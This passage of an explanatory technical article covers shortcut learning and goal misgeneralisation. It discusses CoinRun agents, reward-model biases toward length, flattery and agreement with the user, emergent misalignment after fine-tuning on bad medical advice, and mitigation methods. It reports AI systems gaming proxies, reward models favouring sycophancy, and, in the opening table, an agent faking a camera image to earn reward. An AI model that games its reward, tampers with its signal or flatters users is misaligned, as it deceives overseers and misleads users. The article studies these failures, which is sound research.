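| Reporting what raters will wrongly believe | Often not | The labels reward the raters' mistakes |
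| Faking a camera image of stones | Cheap to check, expensive to achieve | The reward depends on the image, and the agent has become able to fake it |
| Predicting health-care cost instead of illness | Irrelevant | The designers chose the wrong target |

Ease of computation is a good explanation when the training signal is correct or nearly so, the proxy and the intended feature predict it about equally well, and the proxy takes less computation from the learner's initial representation. The fruit classifier meets all these conditions. An agent that learns to seek red things might meet them too, but if its network already represents doors and colours equally well, the random seed may determine which feature it learns to seek.

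Ease of computation is a poor explanation when the training signal itself favours the proxy. A network that reproduces its raters' mistakes, or predicts medical bills because its designers made them the target, is doing what the signal rewards, and may do so even when the proxy is hard to compute. A better learner with more data would be more likely to fail in this way, but usually less likely to rely on an easy feature such as average colour.

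To tell the two cases apart, researchers can try retraining the system with more correctly labeled examples in which the intended feature and the proxy disagree. If the system then switches to the intended feature, the original signal separated the features too weakly, and the system may well have learned the proxy because it was easier to compute. If the system was already getting a higher reward from the proxy before the change, ease of computation is not needed to explain the failure.

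## Evidence from agents, reward models and language models

In the experiments with banded coordinates, researchers built data in which some features were harder to compute than others, then observed which feature the network used. With game-playing agents, reward models and language models, researchers have mostly started from an unwanted behaviour and then proposed that the feature behind it was easier to learn, often without measuring how hard any feature was to compute.

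| System | Training signal | Intended feature | Proxy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a platform game | Reward for touching a coin | Where the coin is | Move right | Assumed |
| Tree-harvesting agent | Reward for each tree chopped | How many trees are left | Chop any tree | Assumed |
| Maze agents seeking coloured shapes | Reward for reaching one object | Colour and shape together | Colour or shape alone | Inferred from behaviour |
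| Reward model | Choices between pairs of answers | Quality of the answer | Length, formatting, agreement with the user | Partly measured |
| Language model trained on bad medical advice | Bad answers to medical questions | Whether the question is medical | Answer badly on any topic | Measured by the size of the weight change |

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

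An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected is misleading on its own. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. That was only 3.63% better than the study's baseline, and avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the real coin slightly less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

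Langosco and colleagues say that moving right "appears to be easier" to learn, but they did not measure this. Their claim is plausible because an agent can run right without locating a coin. However, the agent has to detect enemies and obstacles anyway, so detecting a coin too may take little extra computation.

The main rival explanation is missing data. The coin was at the far right of every training level, so seeking the coin and running right earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. In the language-model experiments of Lovering and colleagues, a few counterexamples were enough to make models use the intended feature when it was about as easy to extract as the proxy. If the same holds for agents, the 2% result suggests that the coin was not much harder to use than the direction.

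Missing data explains why training did not correct the agents, but not why they consistently ran right across random seeds. Exploration might explain this, because an untrained agent finds the coin only by reaching the right-hand end. Training therefore first strengthens moves to the right, however easy the coin is to detect.

A maze experiment in the same paper is better evidence for a preference that survives some contrary data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner. However, going to the corner first added only a few steps, so training put little pressure on them to change.

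In another environment, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened because keys provided a less sparse goal than opened chests. Keys are not obviously easier to detect than chests.

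The two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different proxies. The *actor* chooses the actions, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept running right in all 114 cases. A single ranking of features by how easy they are to compute cannot explain both results, but a separate ranking for each part's task might. The actor can output "right" without locating anything, while the critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and the wall is a good sign of that.

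### Agents that chop trees and collect shields

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns a reward for each tree it chops on a small grid. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best long-term policy is to leave most alone. The agent learns continuously, and the environment never resets.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped trees, so the grid usually held 10. As it improved, its reward rose, but then it cleared almost the whole forest and earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. In a version where trees could not grow back on an empty grid, the agent chopped down every tree.

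Chopping every tree takes less computation than counting the trees and comparing the count with a threshold, but the researchers did not measure the difference. The agent's experience explains the failure at least as well. Until the forest collapsed, chopping more had always brought more reward, because the agent was too unskilled to cause a shortage. Its later recovery shows that it could learn the more complex rule once it had experienced a shortage.

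Another of their experiments changed the training data but kept the features the same. Agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the test's full 200 steps. Shields were equally easy to detect in both cases, so the difference came from what the agents had experienced in training.

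In a third case, which the researchers found in an existing system instead of designing it, training may have made the proxy easy to compute. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, sometimes alongside a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner, and kept following when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, even though it could observe that it was losing points. Training had never included an unreliable partner, so missing data is again enough to explain why training didn't correct the behaviour. But the agent was also trained to predict the partner's position as a separate task. The network therefore already had to compute where the partner was, and following it needed little more computation.

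Shah, Varma and colleagues point out that their account of goal misgeneralization does not predict which goal an agent will learn. They designed many of their examples to produce such failures, so the examples provide little evidence of how common the failures are.

### Later work on goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization can be possible simply because counterexamples are rare in training, however easy or hard the features are to compute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for agents whose training can stop at any policy close enough to the best one. Suppose a mouse looks for cheese that is in the top left corner of a maze in 99% of training levels, and its return in each level is between 0 and 1. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible.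 If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return, it can stop at this one.

The loss can be much larger after training. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the new levels, and going to the corner loses more than half of the possible return in each of those, the average loss exceeds 0.45. The theorem shows that training could end with the corner-seeking policy, but it doesn't predict whether training will find that policy or the cheese-seeking one, because it leaves out which policies the learner tends to find. In the paper's experiments, standard training on randomly generated levels did produce corner-seeking agents, while methods that searched for levels where the agent did badly produced fewer.

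In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the learner's preferences directly. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, 12 on a single object and 96 first on one object and then on another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that never appeared in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

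The researchers gave each object a score, as in a chess rating system, and the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape generally affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. The yellow-line maze had seemed to show the opposite, until Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that result to colour channels.

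Brown and Young call the stronger features more salient, but they infer salience from the agents' choices. Saying that agents prefer crosses because crosses are salient explains nothing until someone measures salience separately. A cross might take less computation to detect than a ring, or it might stand out more in the image, which would make it more available but not easier to compute. Missing data also matters, because an agent trained only on red crosses has no evidence about whether to follow red things or crosses.

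The 96 agents trained in two stages often kept seeking features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the training order could substantially change the final preferences. Gradient starvation predicts something similar, because once one feature earns the reward, little error remains for learning another. But the old preferences may have persisted simply because the old object never appeared in the second stage, so the agents were never penalised for seeking it.

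### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they often train a *reward model* to score answers in place of people. They collect pairs of answers to the same question, along with a record of which answer a person preferred. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

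P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, the predicted probability that the person preferred A is 88%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.13 if the person preferred A and 2.13 if they preferred B. After training the reward model, developers train a language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

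The reward model's scores are a proxy objective for the language model, and human choices are a proxy objective for the reward model. If the language model writes answers that are too long, either the people preferred long answers or the reward model learned to overvalue length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, which human raters labelled. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model produced both the better and the worse answers by following different instructions.

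| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training on the scores, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training on the scores, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

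For the last row, the researchers compared answers whose lengths were within 20 tokens of each other. On WebGPT, training hardly improved scores at a given length, and almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Yet length predicted the raters' choices only 5.7 percentage points better than guessing.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer was to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but training for length must also have changed the answers in other ways, because picking the longest of eight answers on WebGPT gave longer text than training with the formula did, yet the judges preferred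 it only 48% of the time.

Counting words takes less computation than judging whether an answer is correct. Singhal and colleagues did not measure this difference, but they tracked which comparisons the reward models learned easily. The models' confidence stayed low on most of them. The comparisons they learned with high confidence were mostly those where the longer answer was preferred, and the ones they got wrong with high confidence were mostly those where the shorter answer was preferred. This is what we would expect if length is easy to learn, although this evidence comes from the same models whose preference for length it is supposed to explain.

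The preference for length could also come from longer answers winning more often in the training data, so the researchers also removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation with length disappeared, but the models became less accurate, perhaps partly because they had less training data. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance cannot explain all of the preference there. The reward model may have learned something else that longer answers tend to contain.

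### What the raters prefer

To separate the raters' tastes from the reward model's mistakes, researchers need to know how people judge the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more like a list, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. A second rewrite removed the added feature, so that both versions of each answer were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models.

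The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of raters 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the majority about 15% of the time on lists but more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness.

The raters' preferences explain most of the reward models' preference for lists. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time. The models' preference for jargon looks much stronger than that, but the test makes small preferences look large because it records only which answer scores higher. If a reward model had learned exactly that jargon wins 54.4% of the time, it would give the answer with jargon a slightly higher score whenever two answers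 differed only in jargon, and the test would show a preference of 100%.

The raters in the experiment liked jargon less than the training data would suggest. One explanation is that jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary answers, and the reward models learned to score the jargon itself highly. Jargon is clearly a proxy feature here, but not clearly one that is easy to compute. Lists are easier to detect than vagueness, because detecting vagueness requires some understanding of what the answer claims. If ease of computation were the main cause of these errors, there should be more disagreement about lists than about vagueness, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found the reverse.

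The reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, so rater preferences could explain this. But the commercial models used as judges preferred such answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some have produced reward models that prefer shorter answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer padded to almost three times the length. The oldest model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones favoured the short answers, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling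 in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models penalised longer answers to mathematics problems.

Reward models may keep using length partly because it is easy to compute. But measuring length takes the same computation whether a model rewards it or penalises it, so the training data must determine which the model does.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They chose questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added the user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Lack of ability is not a good explanation, because the models had just picked the right answer, although a weak model will sometimes have done so by luck. The models may have favored agreement because checking for it is easier than solving the problem, or because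 human raters sometimes prefer it too. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The same study comes closest to measuring how much computation a feature takes in a reward model. The researchers looked for a single direction in a model's internal values that corresponded to each unwanted preference. Removing that direction greatly reduced the effects of length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. The method could not reduce the preference for agreement with the user without also damaging useful behaviour. The researchers call the first three biases low-complexity and the preference for agreement high-complexity.

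Removing a feature, like reading it with a linear layer, does not measure how hard the feature was to learn. Removal can also fail for reasons unrelated to complexity. If the model represents agreeing with the user and being right along the same direction, removing the first will harm the second, even if both are easy to compute. Still, the results count against the idea that reward models rely only on the simplest features.

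Reward models also respond to how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's writing, which seems quite hard to compute from text alone. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models. The correlation with the reward models' scores was weak on average, about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which may already represent these differences in style.

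There is also growing evidence that the preference data contains these cues. Without using a reward model, *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models, for features that predict which answer people chose. In one part of the collection, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length or format rather than particular words. In the safety part, one kind of apologetic refusal predicted the choice with 100% precision. A reward model trained on similar data could learn these cues simply because they are predictive.

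Such cues can also hide how poorly a reward model measures quality. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models scored close to chance in a hard setting that controls for style. Cues often occur together, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) documents for length, flattery and confidence, so a model's response to one cue does not establish that the model learned that cue rather than another.

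### Bad medical advice and general misbehaviour

Researchers have tried to measure why training a language model favours one solution over another. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found this effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. It also reports that experts surveyed before the first results came out had not expected the effect, so they had not recognised whatever makes it easy for a model to learn to behave badly in general.

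A model trained on bad medical answers can fit them in at least two ways. It can learn a narrow solution, which is to give bad advice only on medical questions, or a general one, which is to behave badly in general. Both solutions fit the training examples, because all of the questions are medical. The general solution seems simpler, because it does not have to depend on the topic.

*Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a research update on the AI Alignment Forum, compares models trained to give bad answers only to medical questions with models that also give them on other topics. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. To limit the bad answers to medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other topics. With that penalty, the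 model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They repeated the comparison with three kinds of change to the model: a fixed list of numbers added to its internal values at one layer, and *LoRA adapters* of two sizes. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. They then measured two properties of each solution.

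- *Efficiency* is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change. The researchers scaled each set of added weights up and down and recorded the loss. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and typically did so with smaller weights.
- *Stability* is how well the solution survives disturbance. The researchers replaced the weights x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80% of the original weights and adds 60% of the noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every level of noise.

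They also removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training. It drifted back to the general solution.

These measurements are much better evidence than a guess about which solution sounds simpler. However, they don't measure computation, because adapters of the same size perform the same number of multiplications whatever they have learned. A small change in the weights is closer to a short description, given what the model already represents. The general solution also changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions, so measuring size by the change in answers reverses the order.

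This case also differs from the fruit classifier, where the easy-to-compute feature was slightly worse at predicting the labels. Here the general solution has a lower loss on the training data, so minimizing loss may be enough to explain why training finds it. That still leaves unexplained why a model that has to behave badly only on medical questions fits the medical examples worse.

A comment below the post suggests that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question. If the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22. If the narrow model gives it 0.82 when it recognises the question, but only 0.01 in the 2% of cases where it does not, its average loss is 0.29, even though it does better than the general model on 98% of the questions. Another comment objects that language models recognise medical questions very reliably and could treat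 doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not tested this explanation. Another possibility is that the penalty that kept the model narrow also limited how well it fit the medical examples.

Missing data is a less convincing explanation here than it was for CoinRun. The researchers mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, which gave the model direct evidence that it should behave badly only on medical questions. The model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. The general misbehaviour disappeared when they diluted the bad advice to one part in twelve, but the model then also mostly stopped giving bad medical advice, doing so less than 5% of the time.

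Another explanation comes from how the researchers made the data. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice when given a short instruction to be subtly harmful. One commenter points out that it may be easier for a model to learn that instruction as a general change of personality than to learn a conditional rule. This explanation still appeals to simplicity, but it depends on how the examples were written as well as on their medical content.

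### Independent tests of the general solution

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using learning rates that fell steadily, restarted or cycled up and down. No run reached an equally low training loss with meaningfully better behaviour elsewhere, as some might have if a narrow solution were easy to reach. In most of their experiments, a lower loss on the narrow data was associated with more general misalignment.

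This supports the claim that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why. The model may also be forgetting its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. A preference for "behave badly everywhere" over "behave badly about chemistry" cannot easily explain why good answers had this effect. Forgetting can explain it, but is not a full explanation, because the fine-tuned models usually scored differently from the model before its safety training.

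Some of the effect may also come from details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of this recovery depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour. Response length, an easily computed feature that also affects reward models, had made a change in the models' behaviour look like a change in their values.

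*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalisation as an open question. It notes that misalignment scores for identical answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold. A low score can also reflect a general loss of ability. These scoring problems affect figures such as the 40% rate of misaligned answers more than they affect the efficiency and stability results, which compare training losses and need no judge.

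## Ways to make a network use the expensive feature

A network is most likely to rely on a proxy when the proxy predicts the labels nearly as well as the intended feature and takes less computation. To discourage this, designers can make the proxy less predictive, make the intended feature easier to compute, or change how the network learns. Each remedy also tests explanations for the preference, because changing its true cause should change which feature the network uses.

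### Making the proxy less predictive

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which the two features disagree. A few can be enough. Agents that had learned to run to the right pursued the coin much more reliably once researchers placed it at random in 2% of the training levels.

When new examples are hard to get, designers can rebalance the ones they have. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, where all but 240 of the 4,795 training photographs (about 95%) show a bird against a matching background. They sort the photographs into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the network is least accurate. The colour rule for fruit has an average accuracy of 98% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

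*Subsampling* discards photographs until every group is the same size. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 photographs, so 224 remain in total. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all the photographs. Training on less than 5% of the data gave a better result, so the ordinary network's problem was not a lack of data. But these networks had already been trained on ImageNet. A network with random initial weights could hardly learn to recognise birds from 224 photographs.

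Reweighting keeps every photograph but makes the rare ones count for more in the loss. If each of the 200 green apples counts 25 times, they carry as much total weight as the limes, and greenness no longer helps tell the two fruits apart. This benefit may not last. Puli and colleagues point out that weighting leads to the same maximum-margin solution as ordinary training. Once a network has memorised the green apples, multiplying their tiny loss by 25 changes little. Subsampling does change the final solution, but the smaller dataset makes overfitting more likely.

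Both methods need someone to mark which photographs break the pattern. *Automatic feature reweighting* uses the network's own mistakes instead. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label and γ is a number the designer chooses. (The method also corrects for classes of different sizes.) Suppose the network uses only colour and γ is 4. The network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.04 for a green apple and nearly 1 for a red one, so each green apple counts about 47 times as much as a red one. If the held-out photographs have the same mix as the training set, the green apples also outweigh all the limes together, and "green means lime" becomes a losing rule.

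This works only if the mistakes are informative. A mislabelled lime also gets a low p, and so a high weight. If the source contains no green apples, the colour rule makes no mistakes, so there are none to give more weight to.

### Making the intended feature easier to reach

Pretraining can reduce the extra computation that the intended feature needs, as it did for dogs and cats, but the pretrained network still relied on backgrounds to classify birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such a network often recognises the bird, but the background has more influence on its classification. They trained one network only on photographs in which bird and background matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test photographs and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

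One remedy is to retrain only the last layer. Researchers train a network on all the data in the usual way, discard its last layer, freeze the rest, and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. Fitting the new layer can take minutes on a single graphics processor.

They compared this with subsampling and two other methods. *Group DRO* gives more weight during training to the group on which the network currently performs worst. *Just Train Twice* trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Gender is the proxy, because only 1% of the training photographs show blond men.

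| Method | Group labels it uses | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation data | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation data, to fit the layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

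The new last layer lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Some loss is expected because background and gender help predict the labels in these datasets.

The Waterbirds and CelebA networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned the intended feature then. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on images that stacked an easy digit above something harder. When the digit predicted the label 99% of the time, a new last layer could classify the harder half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit predicted the label every time, the new layer still did well if the harder half showed clothing or another digit, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

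A network can learn a feature without using it in its answers, and a training set with 1% counterexamples can be enough for this. This is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, who measured the network's answers when the features were perfectly correlated. Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature is an exception, because it was mostly missing from the last hidden layer when the network was not using it. Training a new last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers do not provide.

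Retraining the last layer may also recover only part of a feature. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, then tested it on images whose shape and texture suggested different classes. The share it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images gave 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with full training.

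In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that a new last layer brought large improvements when it was fitted to data better balanced than the training set, but none when the data were equally unbalanced. Some earlier work had suggested that it helps even in the second case. They found little support for their first hypothesis, that the new layer benefits from gradient descent's tendency toward large margins. The layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly, and the smallest margin was a poor guide to accuracy on each group. They conclude that the gains come mainly from balance, including the hidden balancing that automatic feature reweighting performs. The method therefore needs at least indirect information about which examples break the pattern.

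### Changing the loss

If training for large margins leads networks to learn shortcuts, a loss that stops rewarding large margins should help. Puli and colleagues designed several. One uses the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin u, then treats any larger margin m as 2u − m. With u = 2, a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a margin of 3 gives 0.31 and a margin of 5 gives 1.31. The loss is lowest when every example has a margin of exactly u. A network that relies on colour gives red apples larger margins than green ones, so it could lower the loss by using object type, which would even out the margins.

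The best of these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 82.8% on CelebA, in experiments that used group labels to choose settings such as the learning rate. The main attraction of these losses is that they can work without group labels. Without any, the best results were 78.7% on Waterbirds and 76.7% on CelebA, compared with 69.1% and 57.5% for ordinary training. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on CelebA without group labels, at 53.3%.

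The results support the margin explanation, but each average covers only two runs, and changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the CelebA result for ordinary training by more than 20 percentage points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both settings also limit margins. Ordinary training on CelebA scored 72.8% in their experiments and 46.9% in those of Kirichenko and colleagues, so comparing numbers across the two papers is not a reliable way to rank methods.

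The method assumes that the intended feature determines every label, which is true for correctly labelled fruit but not for the pooled chest X-rays. It also doesn't guarantee that a large network will use the intended feature. When a network has more parameters than training examples, many functions give every example the same margin, and some of them use colour and memorise the green apples.

### Changing the network's units

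Designers can also change the nonlinear function that each unit applies. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the curve fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the curve to lower the loss on separate validation data and restarts the inner loop with new initial weights.

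They tried this on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, both of which predicted the label. A ReLU network used the digit, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing when only the photograph predicted the label. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the network relied on them much more. Another activation function strengthened its preference for digits.

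The data and training procedure were the same in each case, so gradient descent does not always produce a preference for digits. This fits the counting explanation, because the curve affects how many parameter settings compute each function. But the path of training also matters. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs never reached that of a network trained on photographs alone.

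To choose the curve, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. A designer who has such images could train on them instead.

Removing the preference for simple functions everywhere would also be a mistake. On four standard image collections, the learned activation curves barely improved classification, and some closely resembled a smooth version of ReLU already in common use. The gains were much larger on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as addition with a remainder, where one shared curve raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. Even there, some networks with learned curves lost accuracy after long training, whereas ReLU networks that eventually found the rule stayed accurate.

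Swapping the whole architecture involves a similar trade-off, as Paren's comparison of perceptrons with Transformers showed.

### Training predictors that disagree

Designers can train several predictors that use different features and select one afterwards, rather than trying to make a single network use the intended feature. An ordinary ensemble doesn't help because its members tend to learn the same easy feature, so training must push the predictors to differ.

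*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that uses unlabelled images from the setting where the network will be used. DivDis gives the network two or more final layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels, and an extra term in the loss penalises the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which should make those answers statistically independent. Training the heads to give opposite answers instead could fail, because a head that reverses every answer of a colour rule still uses colour. Another loss term keeps each head from giving every image the same answer.

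A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. Sometimes a person can choose a head without new labels by looking at which part of a training image each head responds to. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a related approach called *concept extrapolation*, in which a system develops several ways to extend a concept beyond its training data and gets guidance on which one people meant.

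Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. With 4 labelled photographs from the new source, it also did better than retraining the last layer on 128. But on the ordinary version of CelebA it reached 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice, which used group labels to choose its settings.

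How well these methods work depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. In the shop where half the apples are green, colour and object type agree on 75% of photographs and share about 0.31 bits of mutual information. DivDis would therefore penalise a pair of heads that used those two features, although the designer wants that pair. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using stacked digits and photographs. DivDis worked best when the two features agreed on half of the unlabelled images. D-BAT, another method, which rewards outright disagreement, worked best when the features never agreed. At other levels of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

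They also found that the second-best choice of architecture or pretraining could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that using more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement. The experiments always selected the best available predictor, so choosing the wrong one did not cause these losses. The second feature the method finds still depends on which features the network tends to learn.

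*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced D-BAT, describes another way that training predictors to disagree can fail. If telling labelled images from unlabelled ones is easier than learning a new feature, the predictors can use that distinction to disagree. For example, if the shop has yellowish lighting, a second predictor could use colour on the training photographs and reverse its answers whenever it detects that lighting, without learning anything new about fruit.

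Other methods need no unlabelled images. One is to train a second network without the directions that the first relied on most, as Morwani and colleagues did with the values from ResNet-50. They measured the share of the more accurate network's mistakes that the other network did not make. For two types of object, this share was 21.2%, compared with 3.9% for independently trained networks, though the two networks still had nearly four fifths of these mistakes in common. Averaging the two networks' outputs also made the predictions more tolerant of random noise.

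Yunis's similar method, which eventually made a small network use the photographs below the digits, did not carry over to larger networks. He trained ensembles on ImageNet and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features on a different collection of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with his method and 29.8% with ordinary ensembles. He suspects that later networks learned the same features as earlier ones, in a rearranged form. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' representations raised accuracy to 35.7%, but none of the versions he tried clearly improved language models.

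### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Designers of language models can sometimes account for the proxy in the prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, introduced in 2025, each training prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, while the training answers stay the same. The designers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

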